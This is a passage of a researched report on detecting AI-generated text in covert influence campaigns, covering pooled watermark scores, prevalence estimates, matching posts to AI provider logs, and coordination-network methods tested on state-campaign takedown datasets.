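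When posts are pooled, the detector needs to count each repeated phrase only once, as detectors normally do. Suppose an innocent supporter ends twenty posts with the same 20-token slogan, and 14 of its tokens are green. About one slogan in 17 will have at least that many by chance. Counting the slogan twenty times adds 80 surplus green tokens and raises z by about 5. Counting it once removes this error but leaves less text to score. Twenty 50-token posts that share the slogan then have 620 tokens instead of 1,000. The detector should also score each post separately and then add the counts, because joining the posts creates sequences of tokens that nobody wrote.

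Investigators must choose the posts before they see any scores. If somebody pools the 20 posts with the most green tokens out of 200 human-written posts from one account, z will be nearly 8 even though there is no watermark. Choosing accounts by their scores produces the same false signal, as does adding posts until the result looks convincing. Investigators can safely pool every post from an account in a given month, or every comment under a given video, as long as they fix the rule in advance and count how many groups they test.

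New accounts are harder to test. Sneer Review often seems to have created an account for a single comment, which leaves no other posts to pool. Investigators can instead pool posts from several accounts if they have a reason to group them that doesn't depend on the watermark, such as a shared creation date or the same links. A positive result shows that the group's posts contain watermarked text, but not which accounts it came from. If the group includes genuine users whom the operation recruited or copied, the test cannot separate them from the other accounts.

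### Averaging detector scores

Investigators can also average a machine-text detector's scores over an account's posts, but the errors don't cancel as reliably as they do with a watermark score. With a sound key and no repeated phrases, the green-token counts of unmarked posts are independent, so chance errors average out. A detector's errors depend partly on the writer. Someone whose plain, tidy prose resembles a chatbot's will get a high score on most of her posts, so adding more of them strengthens the false evidence that a machine wrote them.

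The average score over n posts has a variance of roughly τ² + σ²/n, where τ² is the variance between people and σ² is the variance between one person's posts. Pooling posts reduces only the σ²/n term.

Yang and Menczer tested OpenAI's 2023 classifier on accounts in fox8. Combining all of an account's tweets into one text failed because most of the combined texts scored near zero. Scoring each tweet and averaging the results worked better. At the best threshold, the F1 score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.84 out of 1.

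The researchers then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts that had posted in May 2023, and it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the 250 had just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored above the threshold. Accounts with at least four usable tweets scored about the same on average as the human accounts in the original test. Requiring a minimum number of posts therefore prevents some of the worst errors, but the threshold, which was chosen on equal numbers of bots and humans, was still far too low for a population with few bots.

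Trokhymovych and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with their own classifiers. The best, based on the multilingual model mBERT, had an AUC of 0.720 on single fox8 tweets and 0.989 on accounts. With only 20 tweets per account, its AUC was about 0.97. Binoculars improved much less, from 0.550 on single tweets to 0.688 on accounts.

If the errors on different tweets were independent and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, pooling 20 tweets would have raised mBERT's AUC to about 0.995. The shortfall suggests that some of the error is shared across an account's tweets and doesn't average out, although fox8 may also have posted some tweets that no model wrote. The classifier that did best on single tweets, with an AUC of 0.722, came third on accounts, so single-post results don't show which detector is best for pooling.

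Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the bots in fox8 are easy to detect, because they date from 2023 and exposed themselves with careless posts. The test was easier still because the human accounts' tweets were all older than ChatGPT. It therefore included no honest person who writes with AI, and couldn't show whether a classifier would mistake such a person for a bot.

Fox8 was a real botnet, but it mainly promoted cryptocurrency and wasn't clearly meant to sway politics. The CopyCop study is the nearest equivalent for a political operation. Icard and colleagues asked seven language models to rewrite each article, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less than human writing. On average, five of the models changed the CopyCop articles less than those from a French newspaper group. This is a pooled result, but it concerns long articles, and the two collections differed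 in much more than who wrote them. No published study appears to have pooled watermark scores by account on a real campaign of short posts, so the figures for watermarks are still calculations rather than measurements.

### How many ordinary people post with AI

The earlier example of comments under a news report assumed that one genuine user in ten wrote with a chatbot. Several studies have tried to measure the real share.

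The best recent figures come from LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 posts published between June 2025 and February 2026, and 23.16% of them fell in EditLens's "AI-generated" class, compared with 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT. If the false positive rate has stayed the same, at least 18% of the recent posts belong in that class:

(23.16 − 6.56) / (100 − 6.56) ≈ 17.8%

The true share is higher if EditLens misses some machine-written posts. But LinkedIn's users may not be typical of users on other networks, and politics was the topic of only 1.6% of posts by those who used AI most, compared with 5.9% for those who used it least.

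Gueorguieva and colleagues found that Pangram classified 8.2% of 15,714 text samples from American candidates' X accounts as wholly or partly machine-written. This figure is not corrected for the detector's errors. The candidates were campaigning under their own names, which makes them a useful comparison for covert political accounts. They almost never disclosed their use of AI; the researchers found one disclosure in all the website text they searched.

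An older estimate for Reddit is much lower. Sun and colleagues, cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), estimated that about 2.5% of 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated. But that period includes almost a year before ChatGPT, and a detector from the same researchers later had an AUC of only 0.58 on the imitated Reddit posts in the 2026 test. For comparison, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which corrects for detector errors, reports that nearly 25% of web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026.

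Estimates like these don't require classifying each text correctly. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes one way to make them for a whole community. The researchers had four language models write posts and replies of the same kind as the real ones, then measured how much higher the average detector score was for these texts than for human ones. If that difference is S and a community's average score later rises by δ, the share of machine-written posts has risen by about δ/S. When a detector scores a model's text only slightly higher than human text, S is small and the estimate becomes unstable.

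These studies don't show how common AI writing is in one-line comments. The LinkedIn and candidate studies excluded very short posts because their detectors couldn't score them. People may be less likely to ask a chatbot for a ten-word reply than for a long post about their career, but someone commenting in a second language may use one for every reply.

### What a flagged account proves

Even a flawless account test would flag honest people who write with the same chatbot that an operation uses. Pooling an account's posts increases their number, because it finds regular chatbot users whom a test on single posts would often miss. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their classifiers to ban accounts automatically, and Dawkins and colleagues point out that AI helps people write clearly in a language they don't know well.

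It is more useful to know whether a group contains much more machine-written text than similar groups do. The pooled count can show this, because the surplus of green tokens grows with the share of marked posts. If 150 of the 199 comments on the video about Mahrang Baloch were marked, and all had 50 tokens, about 61% of all the tokens would be green. Dividing the surplus of about 11 percentage points by the 15 points expected in fully marked text gives a marked share of about 75%, with a standard error of about three points. If comparable videos had a share of 10%, this thread would stand out clearly. In practice, the 15-point figure would be uncertain, because it depends on how predictable the comments are.

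The same method would have failed on the ABS-CBN News report, where High Five posted several hundred of some 23,000 comments. If 300 of High Five's comments were marked, they would raise the thread's marked share by 1.3 percentage points. If one in fifty genuine commenters used the same chatbot, they would contribute more than that. Pooling only the comments from Facebook accounts with no friends would remove most of this dilution.

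## Matching public posts to an AI provider's records

A provider that keeps copies of its model's output can sometimes trace a public post by finding the same words in its records. This can work without a watermark, even on comments too short for any statistical test. The records also identify the customer who requested the text, which no watermark or machine-text detector described so far can do. The EU's code makes this kind of logging optional.

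### From one ChatGPT user to six X accounts

An investigation can start with a suspicious user instead of a suspicious post. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions, since a request for one English tweet is unremarkable. A user who connects through a VPN and asks in Russian for batches of English tweets attracts more attention. Once investigators suspect a user, they can read the stored prompts and outputs, search the internet for the same wording, and list the social media accounts that posted it. They can then ban the user and pass the list to the platform.

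In the Rybar case, the main user wrote prompts in Russian and received batches of comments in English. OpenAI found exact matches for many of these comments on X and Telegram, posted by accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. Six of the seven tweets from one prompt appeared on different X accounts. Comments from another batch appeared on four Telegram accounts, two of which quoted the other two. Readers would have seen separate accounts quoting one another's opinions, but a single ChatGPT user had generated all four texts.

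In a third example, the user pasted in an article by REST Media, an outlet that open-source researchers have linked to Rybar. The article accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, and the user asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article.

These matches are strong evidence of where the words came from, but weaker evidence of who ran the accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to X and Telegram, and the accounts also seem to have posted text that its models had not written. Rybar might have controlled the accounts, paid their owners or sent them suggestions. The user had asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including running X and Telegram accounts and a network of amplifiers. That makes central control or payment more plausible, but doesn't establish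 either for any particular account.

An AI provider can sometimes fill this gap from its own records. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes Iranian users who generated articles for five websites and short comments for more than a dozen personas on X and one on Instagram. Microsoft had already exposed some of the websites, but OpenAI was able to connect them to the personas for the first time because the same set of ChatGPT accounts had produced both the articles and the comments. The Instagram persona posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. OpenAI could recognise the persona's text but needed Meta to recognise the account. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that the account was connected to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022.

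### Searching everything a model has written

A journalist with a suspicious comment has the text but no suspect. To find a match, the provider would have to compare the comment with everything its model has written for anyone. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this, called retrieval-based detection, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*.

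The provider converts each stored output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning or its vocabulary. It converts the suspicious text in the same way and calculates

score = max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the vector for the suspicious text and yᵢ is the vector for stored output i. The fraction is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions and equals 1 when the texts are identical. If its highest value across the stored outputs exceeds a threshold, the provider reports a match. A lower threshold catches more heavily edited text but also flags more human writing that happens to resemble a stored output.

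Krishna and colleagues tested the method on text that another model had paraphrased. BM25, a standard search-engine method that gives more weight to rare words that two texts share, worked best. On 300-token answers by GPT2-XL, an old model, BM25 detected 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased versions at a false positive rate of 1%, while a green-list watermark test detected 55.8%. With 15 million stored outputs to search, BM25 detected 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages.

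Short text was much harder to match. When the researchers cut the paraphrased passages to 20 tokens and searched 2 million outputs, they matched fewer than a quarter of them. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, so the toll comment would be just long enough and a ten-word comment far too short. The passages were in the style of books or Wikipedia articles, so the results for real comments could differ.

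The low rate for 20 tokens applies only to paraphrases. If an operator pastes a comment unchanged, as happened in the Rybar case, an exact search will find it at any length, as long as the record still exists. It is then hard to tell whether the match is meaningful.

Storage cost is not the main obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month in 2023, or 5 terabytes of text, which would roughly fill a portable hard disk. A hundred times as much would still be far smaller than Google's search index, which they put at over 100,000 terabytes.

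### Accidental matches

Somebody who writes "Thank you, Mr President" will match a great many stored outputs without ever having used a chatbot. The expected number of such accidents is about

N × 2^(−H)

where N is the number of stored passages and H is the text's unpredictability in bits. If an unrelated passage has one chance in 2^20, or about a million, of containing exactly the same words, H is 20. A billion passages then give about 950 accidental matches. At 60 bits they give about one billionth of a match, so an accident is practically impossible.

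N, the number of places where a matching post could begin, can be much larger than the number of answers in the provider's records, because a long answer contains many such places. ChatGPT generated an estimated trillion tokens a month in 2023, so one month of its answers contained about a trillion such places. The provider can reduce N by searching only answers from the days before the post appeared.

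| Unpredictability | 10 million passages | 1 billion passages | 1 trillion passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 2,400 | 244,000 | 244 million |
| 20 bits | 10 | 950 | 950,000 |
| 30 bits | 0.009 | 0.9 | 930 |
| 40 bits | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| 60 bits | Practically none | Practically none | Practically none |

If every token were an even choice between two words, as in the earlier watermark example, a 12-token comment would have 12 bits of entropy and the toll comment would have about 60. Matching a stock reply to a provider's records therefore proves nothing, but matching the toll comment's sentence about a mother who pays twice to see her doctor could identify the comment's source.

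The formula assumes that every stored passage is equally likely to match, but accidental matches are most likely between responses to nearly identical requests. Suppose 5,000 genuine supporters each ask a chatbot for a one-line message of thanks to the president, and each has a 1 in 4,096 chance (12 bits) of getting the same answer the operator received. On average, about 1.2 of them will receive the operator's exact comment. Anyone searching the records for that comment would find honest customers as well as the operator.

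Investigators who start from a suspect compare a few outputs with a huge number of public posts. The same formula applies, with N as the number of posts. At 35 bits, a single comment has about a 3% chance of an accidental match among a billion posts. If seven comments from one prompt each have that chance independently, the chance that at least six find a match is about four in a billion. A batch can therefore be convincing evidence even when a single comment from it is not. This doesn't help with seven popular slogans, because each would have many accidental matches.

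### Copied and edited text

A text can be in a provider's records even though a person wrote it. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that anyone can put a chosen text there by asking the model to copy it. Someone could have a chatbot repeat an opponent's post and then announce a match. The dates would expose this trick, because the output would be later than the post. Dates don't help if that person sees a draft and has the chatbot repeat it before it is posted, or if the post's author asks a chatbot to correct the spelling before posting.

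Song and Shahabi propose that a match should count only if the model was unlikely to write those words in response to that prompt. This rule excludes copied text and common phrases. It also excludes the commuter's comment, because her prompt already contained nearly all of it. However, the excluded matches can still be useful in an investigation into deception. If one customer asks for spelling corrections to fifty comments and they appear under fifty names, the matches would suggest deception regardless of who wrote the first drafts.

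Famous passages also cause false matches. If a model has reproduced the Gettysburg Address from its training data, a search of the provider's records would match anyone who quotes it. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well and discarding texts that appear in both the data and the records.

Operators also edit the model's output before publishing it. In two of the cases in its February 2026 report, OpenAI found published articles that matched ChatGPT's output except that somebody had removed the em-dashes, in one case leaving a garbled sentence. A provider can deal with this by ignoring punctuation when it compares texts. Changed words are a bigger problem, because a search that tolerates them also returns more coincidental matches.

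A 50-word comment might have 60 bits of unpredictability and ten plausible substitutes for each word. If the search allows one replacement, 500 versions of the comment count as matches, which removes about 9 bits and does little harm. If it allows five, about 210 billion versions count, which removes about 38 bits. With only 22 bits left, the comment could have some 180 accidental matches in a billion passages, if each version is as likely as the original. A long article has enough unpredictability to remain identifiable after this loss.

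Repeated rewriting can defeat the search even on longer text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced retrieval accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the final versions kept the original meaning, but an operator might not need them to, as long as they still attacked the intended person.

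### When the records are missing

A provider can search only what it has kept. Krishna and colleagues report that in 2023 OpenAI stored conversations for at least 30 days, even if users had turned off their chat history. That is long enough to investigate a current campaign, but if a researcher notices a comment three months later, the record may be gone. Some business customers leave no records to search. Song and Shahabi cite ChatGPT Enterprise as a service that offers "zero data retention".

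Longer storage would help investigators but would expose all other users to leaks. Puccetti considers a log of all outputs incompatible with the right to deletion under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Krishna and colleagues note that operators could use this right to erase evidence, and argue that detecting machine-written text is a good enough reason to override deletion requests temporarily. Such an override seems easier to defend for an account already under investigation than for everyone else's private conversations.

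Each provider also sees only part of an operation that uses several models. The user behind "No Bell" asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and later asked it to modify an image that Gemini had apparently made. With text, an operator could generate a comment in one chatbot and reword it in another, so the second provider would hold the final wording and the first might have only a loose match. Nobody holds central records for a model that runs on the operator's own computer.

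Some information about a post's origin may be recoverable without the provider's logs. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) presents a statistical test for whether a particular model wrote a text. The test measures how improbable each token is under another model and compares the average with the one expected if the suspected model had written the text. In experiments, performance became stable at lengths between 30 and 150 tokens, a range that includes the longest tweets. But the test requires the prompt, which an outsider rarely has. It makes more errors when distinguishing models of the same family, and it often needs longer samples of factual text. A correct result identifies only the model, not the customer who used it.

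### Should the public be able to search the records?

Puccetti proposes a public service run by a trusted authority. Anyone could submit a text, and the service would check it for signed metadata and then send it to each participating provider's detection system. In a looser version, several trusted third parties would do the same job. If providers included their logs, the service could recognise distinctive comments too short for a watermark test. It could also let outsiders check a provider's claims. At present they have to trust OpenAI when it says that a tweet matches an output, even when the campaign was attacking OpenAI.

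The main objection is privacy, because a search result reveals something about another person's conversation. An employer who suspects someone has drafted a complaint about one of its factories could submit likely opening sentences, changing the name of the factory until one matched. Krishna and colleagues suggest admitting only trusted users, limiting the number of searches and answering only yes or no. The first two measures would help. Answering only yes or no hides the rest of the conversation, but the employer could still confirm that someone had drafted a complaint and identify the factory.

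A public service would also have the drawbacks of a public watermark detector, since operators could test whether their edits avoided a match and honest people would face unfair accusations. If it answered only yes or no, it would also leave out the most useful information in the records, which is whether twenty comments came from twenty customers or from one.

An investigation of a suspect avoids much of this. The provider examines one customer's conversations instead of everyone's, and it can consider the prompts, dates and any uploaded documents as well as the matching words. The disadvantage is that the provider chooses whom to investigate and what to publish.

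A better compromise would let approved researchers submit a whole group of posts, such as every comment under one video. The provider would report how many distinctive comments matched its records and whether an unusual number came from the same customer, without naming anybody. Researchers would still need to check a positive result, because a legitimate agency may write posts for twenty clients from one account. But the result would help show whether supposedly separate people were working together, which a watermark cannot do.

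### What AI companies and platforms share

Social media platforms and AI providers share information with each other. In the "No Bell" case, OpenAI followed a lead from Meta to a ChatGPT user who was writing posts for fake African news outlets on Facebook. Meta banned the pages. In an earlier case, which NBC Los Angeles reported in May 2024, both companies acted against STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, and announced it in separate reports within a day of each other.

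AI developers have a more formal arrangement among themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The institute describes the agreement as narrow in scope and mentions no requirement for developers to tell social networks which accounts posted comments written by their models.

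A tip also achieves little if the platform ignores it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, found in an undated blog post that Meta and Reddit stood out for their efforts against inauthentic accounts, while other platforms largely failed to act. TikTok removed some suspected Chinese accounts only after a journalist asked about them. In the Rybar case, the most and least viewed of the six X accounts were still online on 26 January 2026, when OpenAI recorded their follower counts. There seem to be no public figures on how many tips AI companies send to platforms, or how many accounts the platforms remove as a result.

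## Finding coordinated accounts from shared behaviour

A platform can compare what its accounts do even without a tip from an AI company. A ten-word comment has too few tokens for a watermark test, but the platform knows which post the comment answered, when it appeared and what else the account did that week. This evidence doesn't depend on the comment's length or who wrote it. If thirty supposedly unconnected accounts keep commenting under the same obscure videos, they are probably not acting independently.

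Researchers look for coordinated accounts by making a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike than chance would explain. Most later studies build on the general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* by Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020).

### From posts to clusters

The analyst starts with a guess about how the operation works and chooses an action that would reveal it. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes software that can search for accounts that repost the same post, post identical or similar text, share the same link, or reply to the same post. Other studies look for accounts that use the same hashtags in the same order. The analyst can also add a time limit so that, for example, two replies count as a match only if they appear within ten minutes of each other.

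Suppose five invented accounts have shared links during the argument about the road toll. The analyst makes a table of accounts against links and gives each link a weight:

| Link | A | B | C | D | E | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council notice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.69 |
| Newspaper story | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.81 |
| Obscure blog post | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 0.98 |
| Obscure video | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 1.25 |
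| Weather forecast | | | | ✓ | | 1.79 |
| Hospital page | | | | | ✓ | 1.79 |

Each link's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. This version of the formula comes from *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026). The formula gives rarely shared links more weight because two people who share the council's notice have less in common than two who share a blog post that hardly anyone reads. An account's entry for a link is the link's weight multiplied by the number of times the account shared it.

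Each account is now a list of numbers, and the analyst compares two lists with the cosine similarity that the search of provider records also used. B and C both shared the council notice and the blog post, so the top of the fraction is 0.69² + 0.98², or about 1.44. The lengths of their lists, which are the square roots of their summed squares, are 1.74 and 1.45. Dividing 1.44 by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 0.57. The full set is:

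| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| **B** | | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| **C** | | | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| **D** | | | | 0.26 |

B and C have two of their three links in common, and so do D and E. Without the weights, both pairs would have a similarity of 0.67. The weights separate the pairs because the links D and E have in common are the two most popular.

The analyst then discards the weak similarities, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, A, B and C remain joined in a cluster, while D and E drop out. With a threshold of 0.3, the analyst also keeps the similarities between C and both D and E, so all five accounts end up in one cluster.

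### How much similarity chance produces

In three of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of similarities between accounts. This is a practical way to limit mistakes, but a percentage cutoff always keeps some pairs, even if every account acted independently.

A fixed similarity threshold also fails to account for how many links each account shares. Suppose a discussion contains 1,000 equally popular links. Two quiet accounts have each shared ten links, with two in common, and two busy accounts have each shared 200, with 40 in common. Both pairs have a similarity of 0.2. If the accounts chose their links independently, the quiet pair would have two or more in common only about 0.4% of the time, while the busy pair would have 40 in common on average.

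A null model makes this comparison for real data by calculating how similar two accounts would be if they had chosen items independently. Silva and colleagues list every use of every item, with the account in one column and the item in the other, and in effect shuffle the item column. This preserves each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but removes any connection between particular accounts and items. For each pair of activity levels, they draw 100,000 random similarities and count how many are at least as high as the two accounts' actual similarity. If that count is β, the p-value is (1 + β)/100,001. A small p-value means that independent choices would rarely produce so much similarity.

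In tweets from a Cuban campaign, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with hashtag similarities of about 0.74. That similarity was suspiciously high for the less active pair (p < 0.01) but lower than expected for the more active pair (p > 0.9). Under the null model, the typical similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to over 0.9 at 500.

A large dataset still produces many small p-values by chance. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and if all the accounts acted independently, about 500 pairs would reach even the smallest p-value that 100,000 draws can give. Silva and colleagues therefore multiply a pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiply the results over all of an account's partners. An account ranks as suspicious if it resembles many others in several ways. The product is only a ranking score,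 not a true probability, because the three kinds of evidence are not independent. A hashtag and a link, for example, often come from the same post.

### Five searches on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried their method on five kinds of behaviour:

| Shared behaviour | Subject | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Using the same account name at different times | A log of accounts that people had checked for automation | 7,879 accounts, including six that swapped names such as @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt and sought money from both sides |
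| Posting similar images | Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them |
| Using the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day | 2018 US midterm elections | 1,809 accounts over about two months |
| Reposting the same tweets | The White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria | Separate clusters attacking and defending the group |
| Posting in the same half-hour periods | Cryptocurrencies | Groups promoting particular coins, and many accounts posting unrelated spam or advertising |

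The researchers had no list of known operations for these cases, so they checked samples by hand. Their results show that the method can find accounts acting together, but not what share of such accounts it finds. They also ran the accounts from the first three searches through software that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. In two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human. A platform that searched only for bots would have missed them, including any run by paid people typing their own comments.

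### Tests on known state campaigns

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know which accounts belonged to an operation. Starting in 2018, Twitter provided that information by publishing the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns.

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, used 49 million tweets from state campaigns, sorted into six groups by country of origin, and about 13 million from ordinary accounts discussing the same topics. They built five networks linking accounts by similar behaviour. With the thresholds from earlier studies, the average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Choosing the best thresholds using the accounts' true labels raised the range to 0.52–0.72. Similar text was the weakest signal in both cases.

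That is a warning for anyone trying to find comment campaigns by looking for repeated wording. The text comparison also left out tweets of fewer than four words, because they mostly added noise. "Thank you, Mr President" would probably be left out, because the software removed common words such as "you" before counting.

Luceri and colleagues got better results by measuring how many other accounts each account resembled, rather than how closely it resembled any one of them. In the toll example, A's similarities to the other four accounts add up to 2.2, while those of D and E add up to about 1.1. The study used a more elaborate measure, eigenvector centrality, which scores an account higher for resembling well-connected accounts. Compared with discarding weak similarities, this raised precision, the share of flags that are correct, by an average of 0.42 with little loss in detection.

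No single action worked for every campaign. For each place of origin, the table gives the share of campaign accounts that Luceri and colleagues found in each network. These shares are not detection rates, since ordinary accounts can appear in the networks too.

| Network | China | Cuba | Egypt and UAE | Iran | Russia | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same links | 77% | 44% | 89% | 61% | 94% | 91% |
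| Same reposts | 58% | 94% | 76% | 62% | 59% | 85% |
| Similar text | 32% | 73% | 81% | 64% | 90% | 77% |
| Same hashtag sequences | 17% | 82% | 70% | 25% | 60% | 38% |
| Fast reposts | 12% | 71% | 11% | 22% | 34% | 61% |
| Any of the five | 84% | 97% | 96% | 87% | 97% | 96% |

Combining the five networks gave an average AUC of 0.83 without training on labelled accounts. A classifier trained on labelled accounts did better. When the researchers mixed all the campaigns, the classifier found 70% of the campaign accounts with a precision of 0.95.

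The null model's results varied more between campaigns. Silva and colleagues tested it on nine campaigns, and the version that multiplied all the evidence had a mean AUC of 0.75. It ranked the accounts almost perfectly for one Venezuelan campaign (1.0) and the Cuban one (0.97), but did little better than guessing for two Iranian ones (0.60 and 0.63). For a third Iranian campaign the AUC was 0.34, which means that ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation's. An analyst wouldn't know in advance how well the method would work on a new campaign.

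### Replies to the same target

Most of these tests rely on reposts, links and hashtags. A comment such as "Shame on you" contains none of these, but it does have a target. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) studied replies by accounts from 43 of the campaigns that Twitter had published. They counted a tweet as the target of a coordinated attack if it had received at least five direct replies from campaign accounts, and found 96,041 such tweets by 15,016 people and organisations. The typical person or organisation had only one tweet attacked, and the typical attack consisted of eight replies, although 54 tweets received more than 1,000.

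The researchers looked closely at two campaigns, from Serbia and Egypt. The main targets were journalists, news organisations, officials and politicians. Accounts in the Serbian campaign posted replies supporting President Vučić and his party. They also flooded the opposition's posts with negative comments, apparently to make the opposition look unpopular. Sneer Review did something similar with its comments about Mahrang Baloch.

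Pote and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise attacked tweets and another to recognise the accounts attacking them. For the first, they compared each attacked tweet with a later one by the same person that no campaign account had answered, so that the classifier couldn't just learn which people attract attacks. Its AUC was 0.88. The second classifier used facts about each account and its replies, and had an AUC of 0.97. This is the strongest result for the kind of short post that fills comment threads, and the method doesn't require accounts to share links or hashtags.

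The score still wouldn't justify automatic bans. The attacked tweets in the test had 7,670 repliers from campaigns and 874,248 ordinary ones. If each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the ordinary repliers, or about 8,700 accounts, would also flag about 4,800 campaign accounts. The flags would be useful for deciding which accounts to examine first.

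The median delay between a tweet and a coordinated reply was three hours. A search for accounts that reply within ten minutes would miss most of these replies, so a strict time limit suits automated reposting better than comment campaigns.

### Tracking time and changes in behaviour

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, avoid a fixed limit by letting the evidence fade as the gap between two actions grows. For each kind of action, the strength of the connection between two accounts is

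w = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

The sum runs over every time one account repeated something the other had done. Δt is the gap between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that used the same item, and β controls how quickly the amount added to w shrinks as the gap grows. Suppose β halves that amount for every ten minutes of gap, and only three accounts used a hashtag. If two of them used it at the same moment, that adds 0.5 to w. A ten-minute gap adds 0.25, and an hour's gap adds less than 0.01. If 1,001 accounts used the hashtag, a ten-minute gap adds only 0.0005.

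For each of reposts, hashtags, mentions and links, the method uses the value of β that divides the accounts most clearly into groups. It then looks for groups across all four networks without merging them, because merging could let an operation hide its coordinated reposts among thousands of random actions of another kind.

The researchers compared 20 methods on 26 campaigns. On a measure that rewards large clusters made up mostly of campaign accounts, the new method had the best average rank, 3.1. An older method, which looks only for accounts that mention the same people at about the same time, came second at 3.4. It did slightly better than the new method on average across all six of the researchers' measures. A reply on Twitter normally mentions the person it answers, so the older method's performance is further evidence that shared targets can expose a comment campaign. The method that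 looked only for shared reposts came last.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, compare each account with its own past. They write its history as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, and start a new segment after each pause of more than an hour. They measure the difference between two segments with a file compression program. If each segment compresses to 100 bytes and the two joined together compress to 110, they contain nearly the same patterns and their distance is 0.1. If the joined version compresses to 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9. A classifier then takes as input the spread of these distances, both for the account's actions and for the content of its posts.

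Accounts from the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, perhaps because they had the same operators or software. A method based on these similarities had an average F1 score of 0.88 over 32 campaigns, compared with 0.76 for posting times, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared reposts. But half the accounts in the test were from campaigns, so flagging every account would give an F1 of 0.67 for the campaign accounts, which is higher than the scores for shared hashtags and shared reposts.

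The comparison also favours the new classifier, because it learned from every other labelled account in the test before judging each one, which the older methods did not do. The result suggests that a platform that has found part of a campaign could use behaviour changes to find the rest, but it is weaker evidence that the platform could find a new campaign. On the fox8 cryptocurrency botnet, simply looking for shared reposts worked better, with an F1 of 0.99 against 0.94.

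### Why takedown lists flatter the scores

Luceri and colleagues point out that Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts it removed. If it found them because they reposted the same things, a method based on shared reposts will find them again. Operations that avoided such patterns may be missing from Twitter's lists of removed accounts. Some of their accounts could even be among those treated as ordinary, so a method that correctly found them would be scored as wrong.

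Choosing ordinary accounts for comparison causes more trouble. For *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) searched for accounts that had used the same hashtags as each of the 26 campaigns on the same dates, then collected up to 100 of each account's posts from those dates. This produced over 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts. For the campaign accounts, however, they had every post since the account opened, including posts from before it joined the campaign.

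Luceri and colleagues' data has the same imbalance. It contains about 2,700 tweets for each account in the Chinese campaign but only about 46 for each ordinary account in the comparison group. An account with 46 tweets has few chances to resemble another account, so some of the apparent coordination may just reflect the campaign accounts' longer records. The null model corrects for this by comparing accounts at their actual levels of activity, which may be one reason its scores are lower.

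Campaign accounts are also far too common in these tests. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) notes that coordinated accounts normally make up a tiny share of the accounts in a discussion, while most earlier work assumes a much larger one. In Luceri and colleagues' test on all the campaigns combined, about one account in 17 belonged to an operation. Given its precision of 95% and detection rate of 70%, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 0.22% of ordinary accounts. On a platform with a million active accounts, 1,000 of them run by an operation, the same classifier would correctly flag 700 accounts and wrongly flag about 2,200, reducing its precision to 24%.

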